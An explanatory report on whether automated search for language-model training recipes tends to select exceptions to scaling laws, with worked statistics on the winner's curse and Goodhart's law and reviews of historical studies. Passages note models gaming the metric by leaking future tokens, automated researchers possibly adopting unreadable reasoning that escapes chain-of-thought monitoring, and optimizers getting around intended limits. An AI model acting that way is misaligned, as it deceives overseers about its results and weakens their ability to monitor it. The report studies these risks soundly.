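# Does automated search for AI training recipes select exceptions to known scaling trends?

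## Training recipes, the fitted compute frontier and kinds of outlier

Automated recipe search uses a program or an AI agent to look for more efficient ways to train language models. The program changes part of the training procedure, trains a small model, and keeps the change if the result beats the best so far. Developers of large models plan their training runs using empirical trends that have held across many earlier runs. The best known is the scaling law, which predicts how far a model's error will fall as training computation increases. One argument is that automated search tends to select recipes for which these trends fail, because a recipe wins by beating the trend. The counterargument is that most gains found so far have been small and have left the trends unchanged.

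### Recipes, loss and compute

A training recipe is everything a developer chooses before a training run. It includes the architecture (the layout of the network, today usually some form of Transformer), the optimizer (the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the network's weights), the hyperparameters (numerical settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of those changes), the schedule for varying settings during the run, and the selection of training data. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) also counts compression and low-level systems code.

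A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The relevant loss here is measured on text the model did not train on. Different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so search projects often use bits per byte (BPB), which sums the negative logarithms in base 2 and divides by the number of bytes in the text. Lower is better on both measures.

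Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in a training run. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter (adjustable weight) for each token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs C ≈ 6ND. For example, training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs.

The scaling law connects the two quantities:

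L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L(C) is the lowest loss that a recipe reaches with compute C. E is the loss that remains however much compute is used, because text is partly unpredictable. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat E as a property of the data that varies between datasets but not between models. The coefficient A sets the height of the curve above E, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast it falls. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α·log C, a straight line with slope −α.

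The exponents are small. With α = 0.05, ten times the compute removes only about 11 percent of the loss above the floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, presents the fitted line as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

### How researchers fit the frontier

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a law with separate terms for model size N and data D, L = E + P/N^a + Q/D^b, where P, Q, a and b are constants. With a fixed compute budget C, a developer can train a larger model or use more tokens, and some split between the two gives the lowest loss. At that split, the two reducible terms stay in a fixed proportion and fall together as C grows, which yields the single-variable law with α = ab/(a + b). A widely used set of estimates from 2022,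 a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, gives α ≈ 0.154.

Researchers have to find the best split by experiment. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (Jha, Onuţu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A team trains a grid of models that differ in size, number of tokens and hyperparameters. At each level of compute it keeps only the run with the lowest loss, and then it fits E, A and α to the remaining points. The resulting curve is the fitted compute frontier.

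Methods of fitting the frontier vary. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, group runs of similar compute, fit loss against model size within each group, and take the minimum of each curve as a frontier point. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, fixed E at 1.9, and fitted a line to the lower edge of the training curves from 10^16 FLOPs upward, which gave an exponent of 0.093. The earlier estimate of 0.154 came from a different tokenizer and different text, so the large difference does not mean that their recipe scaled worse. Exponents are comparable only when the data, tokenizer and fitting method match.

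The fitted frontier also depends on which runs are included. Jha and colleagues refitted a 14-point frontier using subsets of four points. One subset nearly reproduced the full curve, but another missed it. A fitted frontier also summarizes only what people have tried so far. When a new run lands below it, the new recipe may be better, or the earlier runs may have fallen short of what their own recipe could achieve.

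### Compute-equivalent gain

Loss is an awkward unit for comparing recipes, because a drop of 0.01 is easy to obtain in one part of the curve and expensive in another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common currency. They were interested in improvements made after training, such as teaching a finished model to use a web browser, but the calculation carries over to recipes:

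1. Train with the old recipe at compute C and record the performance.
2. Train with the new recipe at the same compute C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which the old recipe would match the new result.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

A gain of 1.1× thus means that the old recipe needs 10 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

That ratio may differ between compute levels, so Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of compute. The gain is scale-invariant if this function is constant and scale-dependent if it changes with compute. As Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) explains, a developer who knew that a gain was scale-invariant could measure it once, at any size, whereas a scale-dependent gain needs tests at many sizes.

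With a constant gain of 1.1×, the new recipe does as well with compute C as the old one does with 1.1C. Its curve is therefore E + A·(1.1C)^(−α), which equals E + (A·1.1^(−α))·C^(−α). Only the coefficient changes, dropping by about half a percent when α = 0.05, so the line on the log-log plot moves but keeps its slope.

If the new recipe raises α from 0.050 to 0.055 and leaves the floor E unchanged, the two loss curves cross at some level of compute. With C measured in multiples of that level, the old recipe's loss above the floor is proportional to C^(−0.050) and the new recipe's to C^(−0.055), with the same constant. To match the new recipe's loss at C, the old one needs compute C′ such that C′^(−0.050) = C^(−0.055), so C′ = C^1.1. The compute gain is therefore C′/C = C^0.1.

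| Compute, relative to the crossing point | Gain from a constant 1.1× shift | Gain from raising α from 0.050 to 0.055 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1× | 0.79× |
| 1 | 1.1× | 1× |
| 10 | 1.1× | 1.26× |
| 100 | 1.1× | 1.6× |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1× | 4× |

Below the crossing point, the recipe with the better exponent performs worse, so anyone testing it at a tenth of that compute would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some real algorithms also hurt performance at small scale but help at large scale.

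In the table, C is the compute used by the new recipe, as in Davidson and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues instead use the old recipe's compute, which gives a gain of about C^0.091 for the same pair of curves, or 3.5× at a million times the compute at which the curves cross. Comparing published multipliers therefore requires knowing which convention each one uses.

### The search loop

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, released a compact version of automated recipe search that runs on a single graphics processor. It works as follows:

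1. An AI agent starts from a working training program and edits it. It may alter the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size or any other setting in that file.
2. The edited program trains a model for five minutes.
3. Separate code, which the agent may not modify, measures the model's bits per byte on held-out text.
4. If the result has improved, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the edit.
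5. The cycle starts again, about 12 times an hour or 100 times overnight.

Larger systems add memory and parallel workers. Ning and colleagues' system records each trial's hypothesis, code change, and score or cause of failure, and later agents read a selection of these records before proposing changes. The three main searches ran 1,197 trials. The agents kept 45 changes. Another 592 trials ran properly but brought no improvement, and the rest crashed, exceeded a limit or missed a required accuracy.

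A search can also target something other than the loss. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) have agents minimize one resource, such as the number of parameters or the training time, while keeping the model below 1.05 BPB and within caps on other resources. Their simplest method, Sequential Search, keeps one program, tries one change at a time and adopts each improvement that satisfies the limits. Each candidate is trained for at most ten minutes, with one random seed, the number that determines the random parts of a run, such as the network's initial weights.

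Such a loop evaluates each recipe at only one short training length, the search horizon, so it doesn't measure a curve. A limit in minutes also differs from a limit in FLOPs, because code that performs the same arithmetic faster can process more tokens before time runs out. Its score then improves even though its compute-equivalent gain is 1. Ning and colleagues observed this when one agent removed a bottleneck in the attention code and later trials used the time saved to process extra tokens.

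### Four meanings of "outlier"

A recipe looks like an outlier if its result lies below the fitted frontier or off another known trend. The word "outlier" can describe four different situations.

The new recipe may be no better than the old one. Runs with different seeds end at slightly different losses, so anyone who picks the best of many scores will tend to pick a lucky one, which is called the winner's curse. The comparison may also be unfair because nobody tuned the old recipe as carefully as the new one. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) measured this tuning gap for a variant of Muon, a recent optimizer. The variant changes the schedule of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the network's weights slightly at every step. When both methods shared one setting, the variant beat the baseline by 0.035 BPB, equivalent to a compute saving of 1.52×. When Xin tuned learning rate and weight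 decay separately for each method, the gap fell to 0.0026 BPB, a saving of 1.03×. The shared setting had been too strong for both methods, and it had hurt the baseline more. These models were very small, with 1.9 million active parameters, but the mechanism doesn't depend on model size.

A recipe can also save compute without changing the scaling exponent. Muon is the standard example. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which Muon, with properly scaled hyperparameters, improved compute efficiency by about 40 percent over the older optimizer AdamW at every scale tested. Liu and Gore think that nearly all improvements are of this kind. They propose, as a hypothesis that needs more verification, that general mechanisms fix the exponents and that changes of architecture or data move only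 the coefficients. In their account, loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time because of the softmax function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, and in inverse proportion to the network's width and depth for separate reasons. Together these give α = 1/6 on the compute frontier.

A change of exponent is the more consequential case, and there is some evidence that recipes can produce one. Chen and colleagues tested model growth, which adds layers to the network partway through training. They fitted separate hyperparameter rules for the grown and standard Transformers so that a badly scaled baseline would not make growth appear to improve the exponent. The gain was 1.55× at 10^20 FLOPs and 1.8× at 1.2 × 10^21, and the fitted curves project 2.7× at 10^25. The run at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs used eight times the largest compute in the fit and matched the predicted curve, which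 is good support for the trend over that range. The projection to 10^25 extends the trend by nearly another four orders of magnitude. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) reports a much larger effect in random-feature regression, a simplified setting used in scaling theory. The exponent was about 0.31 with one optimizer and 0.12 with plain gradient descent. The paper leaves open whether a similar effect occurs in large language models.

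Finally, a recipe can break a regularity other than the loss curve. Developers use rules fitted on small models to set the learning rate, weight decay and batch size of large ones, and those rules could fail for a recipe that lies exactly on the frontier. Xin's experiments show a modest example. The best product of learning rate and weight decay rose with model size for both the baseline and the variant, but it rose faster for the variant. The ratio of the variant's best value to the baseline's grew from 1.40 to 1.91 over an eightfold range of active parameters. A rule fitted on the two smallest sizes overshot the best value at the third by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. The rule overshot for the baseline too, so the error is only partly specific to the new recipe. The larger sizes also had only one seed each.

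The argument that search selects exceptions to known trends is about changes in exponent and failures of other regularities. The search loop, however, keeps anything that scores as a gain, and one score is not enough to identify the cause. Suppose a search runs at 2.6 times the crossing compute of the worked example. The constant shift and the higher exponent then both score 1.1×, as does a change with no effect, if it is tested against a baseline whose poor learning rate wastes a tenth of its compute. At a hundred times the search's compute, with every baseline properly tuned, the constant shift still gives 1.1×, the higher exponent gives 1.74×, and the change with no effect gives no gain.

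## The selection argument and when it holds

Even though one score can't reveal a change of exponent, selection could still make such changes more common among the winners than among the candidates. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. A search keeps the recipes that score best, so in the long run it rewards recipes that beat the fitted compute frontier.
2. The frontier summarizes the recipes that people already know.
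3. Researchers have tuned those recipes for years, so a large enough gain over the frontier needs a recipe unlike them.
4. The regularities of deep learning, such as scaling laws and rules for setting the learning rate, come from measurements on the known recipes.
5. Therefore the recipes that a search selects are disproportionately ones for which the regularities fail.

No published work appears to make this argument in full. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) makes a similar point about readable reasoning, which safety work relies on. Developers can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Some experimental methods let models reason in internal numerical states or behind meaningless filler tokens, where a reader can't follow the reasoning. Lermen suggests that an automated researcher optimizing for efficiency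 and capability may adopt such methods. He bases this on the fact that the methods exist, and does not argue that the most efficient methods tend to be unreadable.

The closest match in structure comes from protein design. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023), in *Is novelty predictable?*, consider designers who fit a model to measured proteins, then use it to search for a protein with a property value beyond any yet observed. Such a protein must lie away from the training data, where the model is least trustworthy. *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* (2020) describes the same trade-off between staying near the data, where predictions are reliable, and leaving it to find improvements. Fannjiang and Listgarten add that proteins can be more or less novel. One with a melting point one degree higher is barely novel, and existing models may already handle it well.

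A protein designer chooses candidates using the fitted model, and therefore tends to choose sequences whose quality the model overestimates. A recipe search instead trains and measures every candidate. The scaling law plays no part in the score, so an error in it doesn't help a recipe win. The law matters only later, when someone uses it to predict how the winner will perform with more compute.

### Where the steps are weak

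The premises alone imply only that nobody has checked the regularities on the selected recipes. Concluding that the regularities fail also requires that unfamiliar recipes break them more often than familiar ones. If Liu and Gore are right that general mechanisms fix the exponents, even a very strange recipe would change only the coefficient.

The claim that large gains need unfamiliar recipes also has exceptions. Small gains multiply, so 35 familiar changes with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.02× each would together double efficiency if they didn't interfere with one another.

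The starting recipe may also be far behind the frontier, in which case a large gain over it is weak evidence that the resulting recipe is new. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, gave language models a baseline program that took 35.9 minutes to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set loss. The best recipe from their search took 19.7 minutes. The human record for the same task was 2.1 minutes in December 2025, so a search could have made the baseline 17 times faster using only techniques that people had already found.

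### A mixture model

The effect of selection depends on how often unusual recipes succeed. Suppose that 95 percent of candidates are small tweaks, such as a different learning rate, and 5 percent are structural changes, such as a new type of attention layer. The true gains of the tweaks follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in arbitrary units. Structural changes are riskier, so their gains have mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Among candidates that gain more than some threshold T, the proportion of structural changes is

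share(T) = 0.05·P(S > T) / [0.05·P(S > T) + 0.95·P(W > T)]

where S is the gain from a structural change and W the gain from a tweak. At T = 1 the two probabilities are 0.369 and 0.159, and structural changes make up 11 percent of the candidates above the threshold. At T = 3 the probabilities are 0.159 and 0.00135, and the share is 86 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for structural changes that do harm on average.

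| True gain above | Structural share, mean gain 0 | Structural share, mean gain −3 | Structural share, mean gain −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 11% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 37% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 86% | 47% | 5% |
| 4 | 99% | 94% | 42% |

A loop that keeps every improvement has a threshold of zero. If the mean gain is also zero, structural changes make up 5 percent of accepted changes, the same as their share of proposals. They supply about 14 percent of the total gain because their successes are larger. Raising their share of accepted changes requires a much stricter filter, such as keeping only the best few of several thousand candidates.

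The share of structural changes among high-gain candidates depends even more on their average gain than on their rarity. If only 1 percent of candidates were structural and their mean gain was 0, they would make up 54 percent of candidates gaining more than 3. If the share of structural candidates were the original 5 percent but their mean gain was −6, they would make up only 5 percent of that group. A mean well below zero is plausible because a new component usually starts with settings tuned for the old one.

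Some evidence, at least from a neighboring field, suggests that most proposed changes do harm. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 separate test items. The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instruction was a single sentence. After that, between 4 and 39 percent of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting, and a few were catastrophic. In the recipe searches by Ning and colleagues, the agents kept only about 7 percent of the changes that ran properly. However, neither result separates tweaks from structural changes, and the model depends on the gap between the two. If tweaks also do harm on average, the structural share goes back up.

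In every column, the share approaches 100 percent as the threshold rises, because the distribution with the larger standard deviation has the heavier tail. But with a mean of −6, only about one candidate in 19,000 gains more than 4. Real gains may also have an upper limit, which a normal distribution lacks.

Structural changes are only a proxy for broken regularities. Suppose that 10 percent of structural changes and 1 percent of tweaks break a regularity, regardless of how much they gain. In the zero-mean case, 1.5 percent of all candidates then break one, compared with 8.7 percent of those that gain more than 3. Selection therefore favors exceptions disproportionately, making them about six times as common, but more than 90 percent of the selected candidates still follow the regularities. If both kinds of change break regularities equally often, selection doesn't change how common exceptions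 are. Some apparent exceptions may also disappear when researchers refit the rule for the new recipe.

### The winner's curse

The model so far selects on true gains, but a search can use only measured ones. Let a candidate's measured gain be m = g + ε, where g is the true gain and ε is noise from the random seed and the evaluation. Suppose that g and ε are normal with mean 0 and independent across 100 candidates, with standard deviations of s = 0.5 percent for g and e = 1 percent for ε.

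The variances of independent quantities add, so measured gains have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²) = √(0.25 + 1) ≈ 1.12 percent. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore appears to gain 2.51 × 1.12 ≈ 2.8 percent.

For normal variables, the expected true gain of a candidate with measured gain m is

E[g | m] = m·s²/(s² + e²)

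Here the fraction is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. On average, only a fifth of any measured advantage is real, and the winner's true gain is about 0.56 percent. The bias comes from selecting the highest of the measurements, each of which is unbiased.

| Candidates | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Apparent gain of winner | True gain of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.7% | 0.34% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.8% | 0.56% |
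| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.6% | 0.72% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.3% | 0.86% |

Testing more candidates does find better recipes, but the overstatement grows faster than the true gain. Testing fewer candidates several times each can be a better use of the same compute. If a search tests 25 candidates with four seeds each, the noise in each average falls to 0.5 percent. The winner then appears to gain 1.4 percent and truly gains about 0.7 percent, which is more than the true gain from testing 100 candidates once each.

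Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, in a paper on business decisions. In their example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction puts it at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. At the wider spacing, the best option has the highest estimate 98 percent of the time. A recipe that really doubled efficiency would therefore be selected because it was better, and luck matters mainly when the candidates are nearly equal.

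*Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that, in randomized experiments, overestimating the winner and choosing the wrong candidate are separate problems. In the example with 100 candidates, the truly best one gains about 1.25 percent on average. The search overstates its winner's gain by about 2.2 percentage points and loses about 0.7 points by picking the wrong candidate. A fresh measurement of the winner corrects the overstatement, but correcting the choice requires re-examining the candidates that lost.

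Hu and Tang derive the same result for loops that keep whatever scores better, and allow for errors that candidates share. If all candidates face the same unusually easy test items, their scores rise together and the ranking doesn't change. Only the part of the noise specific to each candidate produces a lucky winner. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) found that, across 58 classification datasets, picking the best of 80 candidates on the test data inflated accuracy by 0.27 points, whereas a bound that treats the errors as independent gave 1.30. The figure of 2.8 percent above is therefore too high for a search in which candidates share much of the noise. Luck with initial weights is less likely to be shared, since two different architectures can't start from identical weights.

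The loop's acceptance rule can add to the bias. Hu and Tang give the example of a candidate whose true effect is −e, where e is again the standard deviation of the noise. It passes only when the noise exceeds e, and the noise then averages about 1.53e. On average, the accepted change therefore looks like a gain of about 0.5e but is actually a loss of e. If proposals have a mean effect μ below zero, the best rule for a single decision is to accept only measured gains above −μe²/s². With the standard deviations used earlier and a mean of −0.5 percent, this threshold is 2 percent, so a loop that accepts anything above zero will keep many harmful changes.

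Noise also weakens the selection argument. Structural changes made up 86 percent of candidates with true gains above 3 in the zero-mean mixture. If gains are measured with noise that has a standard deviation of 2, the same ratio of noise to typical tweak as in the example above, structural changes make up only 11 percent of candidates with measured gains above 3, and the rest are lucky tweaks. A structural change that scores 3 still has a higher expected true gain than a tweak with the same score (2.1 versus 0.6). But when noise is large relative to the gains, a search mostly selects candidates for their luck, and a lucky tweak is not an exception to any scaling law.

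### Two forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four types, and the two that arise from selection alone apply here.

In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for noise. The winner's curse is this effect when the measure is the short training score and the goal is the true gain. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It can occur even if the winner isn't unusual in any way.

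The selection argument depends on the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways this can happen. A simple fitted relation may have been only approximately right, with errors too small to notice in the familiar range, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Alternatively, the process may change beyond some boundary, as the relation between height and wind speed does at the top of the atmospheric boundary layer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two forms of Goodhart's law to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because the behavior can change sharply.

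For recipe search, what matters is how a recipe's gain at the search horizon relates to its gain in a full-scale run. A structural change could alter this relation in either way, but a high score alone doesn't show that it has. The extremal form requires the best-scoring recipes to be in a different region of recipe space, and the mixture model shows when they would be.

In a case between the two forms, the gain at the search horizon is the gain at full scale plus an independent difference due to scale. This difference behaves like noise, so selecting on the small run favors both recipes with large full-scale gains and recipes whose gains fade. If the two parts also vary equally and have mean zero, half of the winner's apparent gain disappears at full scale. Repeating the small run with more seeds won't help, because the difference is the same each time, but testing candidates in larger models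 can reveal it. This reasoning depends on the two parts being independent. It suggests that the exceptions a short search selects will often be recipes that work unusually well at small scale, and only sometimes recipes with a better exponent.

The effect of hard selection depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. Under the normal noise assumed above, the winner's true gain keeps rising slowly with the number of candidates, but it can fall when the gap is long-tailed. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a related paradox in a simple model of competition, where stricter selection first raised and then lowered the average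 skill of the survivors.

Faulty measurement is at least one source of long tails in recipe search. While Si and colleagues developed their system, models several times changed the attention mechanism in ways that leaked future tokens into the prediction. A model that has access to the next token gets an excellent loss without learning anything useful. The researchers responded by freezing the evaluation settings and having the model predict one token at a time in the final test. Without such a check, the strictest selection would favor leaks over both tweaks and structural changes.

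### Human researchers and automated search

Human researchers are also rewarded, through papers, leaderboards and budgets at AI companies, for recipes that beat the best existing ones, and that pressure helped produce the recipes behind today's frontier models. Every premise of the selection argument therefore applies to people too. If selection alone were enough to break regularities, people would already have broken many of them, and scaling laws would have been of little use across successive generations of models.

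This objection doesn't refute the argument, but it means that anyone who expects automated search to have a different effect has to say what automation changes. The three plausible candidates are the number of trials, the breadth of proposals, and whether anyone asks why a change works.

Automation increases the number of trials. Si and colleagues' system ran 80 ideas per round in the pretraining task, for ten rounds. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) comes with a dataset of 10,469 experiments by AI agents. In the zero-mean mixture, 100 candidates would include, on average, fewer than one with a true gain above 3. Among 10,000 candidates, about 79 structural changes and 13 tweaks would exceed that level, so a strict filter would have plenty of structural changes to choose from. If structural changes average −6, the same 10,000 trials would yield 13 tweaks and probably no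 more than one structural change above 3. With that average, finding six structural changes with gains above 5 would take about a million trials, and almost no tweaks would have gains that large.

Returns to extra trials also diminish. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, the best score approached its ceiling with an exponent of 0.11, so ten times as many trials closed only about 22 percent of the remaining gap. More trials increase the selection pressure toward unusual recipes only slowly, and they also increase how much luck contributes to the winning score.

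However, automated search may narrow as it runs. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed automated loops for 500 iterations on four tasks, including training a small language model from scratch in five-minute runs. It grouped the agents' proposals by each edit's purpose. The number of active groups fell by 50 to 70 percent, even though the edited lines of code stayed as varied as before. The agents began with a strong preference for changes to the optimizer and learning rate, and the acceptance rule strengthened it. Those changes are mostly tweaks, so such a loop would propose fewer structural changes as it went on.

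Si and colleagues saw a similar narrowing when they used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose better ideas. The average idea improved, but the best one did not, because the model settled on a few ideas that were easy to implement. Their evolutionary search, which prompted a model for both variations on successful ideas and new ones, kept producing algorithmic ideas as well as changes to settings. Ning and colleagues describe their agents as applying known techniques.

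Narrow proposals come from the design of particular loops, which developers can change. When He and colleagues modified their loop to favor neglected kinds of edit, reject near-duplicates of recent ones, and undo changes that failed to improve a second measure, the loss of variety fell by 69 percent. Optimizers can also reach solutions that no designer had considered. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects many examples, including systems that got around intended limits. Most of the recipe searches above used models from 2025 or early 2026, and newer models may propose a wider range of changes. An unusually broad search would satisfy the argument's premises better than the loops He and colleagues studied.

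The remaining difference is that a search loop can select a change by its score alone, without an explanation of why it works. A researcher who knows why a change works can often predict where it will stop working. For instance, anyone who asked why scores improved after the attention speed-up in Ning and colleagues' search would have learned that this part of the gain was no evidence about the scaling exponent. Agents in some systems write down a hypothesis before each trial, but a better score doesn't confirm it.

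Several authors expect human understanding to decline as automation increases. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where participants thought that automated research would produce fewer outputs that people can follow and leave less time for review. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents could write about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 full-time readers could get through. Lermen also expects people to stop checking a process that has been right several times in a row.

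Volume is less of an obstacle for recipe search than those figures suggest. Ning and colleagues' agents kept only 45 changes, and a small team could examine each one. Whether anyone does so depends on how the search is run, since human researchers can also skip this step and an AI agent can do it if instructed to.

An agent may not notice on its own that its earlier findings need rechecking when conditions change. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that designed image classifiers, first with 5.8 million parameters on a dataset with 10 classes and then with 22 million on one with 100 classes. The agent carried its tuned settings into the second phase without flagging the change, and it rechecked them only after a human prompted it. The effects of some settings had reversed. Removing mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training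 images, raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the first phase, but using it raised accuracy by 0.77 points in the second. The dataset and model size both changed between phases, so the reversal can't be attributed to scale alone. The paper proposes recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the most important findings whenever those conditions change.

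## Historical studies of where efficiency gains came from

Human researchers have selected recipes for efficiency for more than a decade, so the history of language models shows what such selection has produced. Two studies of that history reached different conclusions. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to published results and found steady progress, with almost no change in scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with old and new recipes side by side and traced most of the gain to two changes that help more as compute grows.

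### A trend fitted to published models

Ho and colleagues gathered the test loss, model size and amount of training data for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They then added calendar time to the scaling law:

L = P·N^(−a)·e^(−p·t) + Q·D^(−b)·e^(−q·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are the rates at which the two parts of the loss shrink when model size and data stay fixed. The formula omits the floor E because the data were too noisy to estimate it. In this model, a year of better recipes is equivalent to multiplying the parameters by e^(p/a) and the tokens by e^(q/b), which is a compute-equivalent gain of e^(p/a + q/b).

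The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Progress at about this rate from 2014 to 2023 would give a 22,000× gain. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, and no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000×. Other published rates are similar, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement is misleading, partly because one of the rates measures the cost of running finished models rather than training them.

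The equation assumes that progress doesn't change the exponents, so Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents could change. They judged each version by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. The preferred model had a mean squared error of 0.049. A version in which all progress came from exponents changing over time had an error of about 0.063, no better than versions with no algorithmic progress. A version that allowed both kinds of progress did as well as the preferred model, but nearly all of its estimated progress left the exponents unchanged. Ho and colleagues concluded that changes in the exponents had been negligible.

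This is good evidence against a gradual drift, but weaker evidence against a single jump when the field changed architecture. A version with separate exponents for Transformers and older networks had an error of 0.050, so the data barely distinguish it from the preferred model. A jump could also look like steady progress. Suppose that one invention brings a gain proportional to C^k, and that developers increase compute 4.1-fold each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume for notable models. The gain then grows by a factor of 4.1^k each year, or 64 percent when k = 0.35, even if nobody invents anything else. In a regression with a term for calendar time, this growth can easily be mistaken for a stream of new ideas.

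Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some developers have better algorithms than others in the same year, which may affect how much data they use. If developers with better algorithms use less data because they can lead without it, the fit underestimates the benefit of data and overestimates algorithmic progress. If they use more data, the fit overestimates the benefit of data and underestimates progress. In simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study, a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year was estimated as 93 percent when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was −0.5, and as 16.5 percent when it was 0.5.

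Whitfill suspects that the estimated rate of progress is too high because the fitted data exponent b was only 0.04, compared with about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed. To a first approximation, this implies that the rate is about nine times too high, or seven times with the value of 0.28 used earlier. Ho and colleagues instead attribute the low exponent to the range of compute in their data. Dividing the whole estimate by nine on a log scale would reduce the total gain from 22,000× to about 3×. That is less than Gundlach and colleagues measured even in tiny models, so the full correction is probably too large.

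More recent data have not resolved whether efficiency gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress from benchmark scores, but it had too few starting models at different compute levels to test this.

### Old and new recipes side by side

Gundlach and colleagues began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. After retuning the learning rate, they measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most components made little difference:

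| Newer component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation | Applies the nonlinear step inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| Normalization before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the layer's values in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Updates the weights | 1.67× |
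| Newer learning rate schedules | Vary the learning rate during training | Under 1.05× |

The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together to approximate an early Transformer, the modern version was 1.33× as efficient as the reverted one, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 3.55×. They also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an architecture that reads text one token at a time, carries a running memory forward, and was standard before the Transformer. The measured gain was 7.9×, compared with a predicted 21.7×. These measured gains come from fitted scaling curves. Individual training curves give 2.7× and 5.9×, respectively, which are still below the predictions.

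Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components suit the networks around them, so an old component hurts performance more in a modern network than it did in its original one. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. Whatever the cause, multiplying separately measured gains is likely to overestimate the total improvement.

Adding estimates from other studies for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total to about 76×. This is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues therefore asked whether some gains grow with compute. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of increasing size, with a separate learning rate rule for each architecture, and fitted a compute frontier to each:

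| Recipe | Coefficient A | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Early Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

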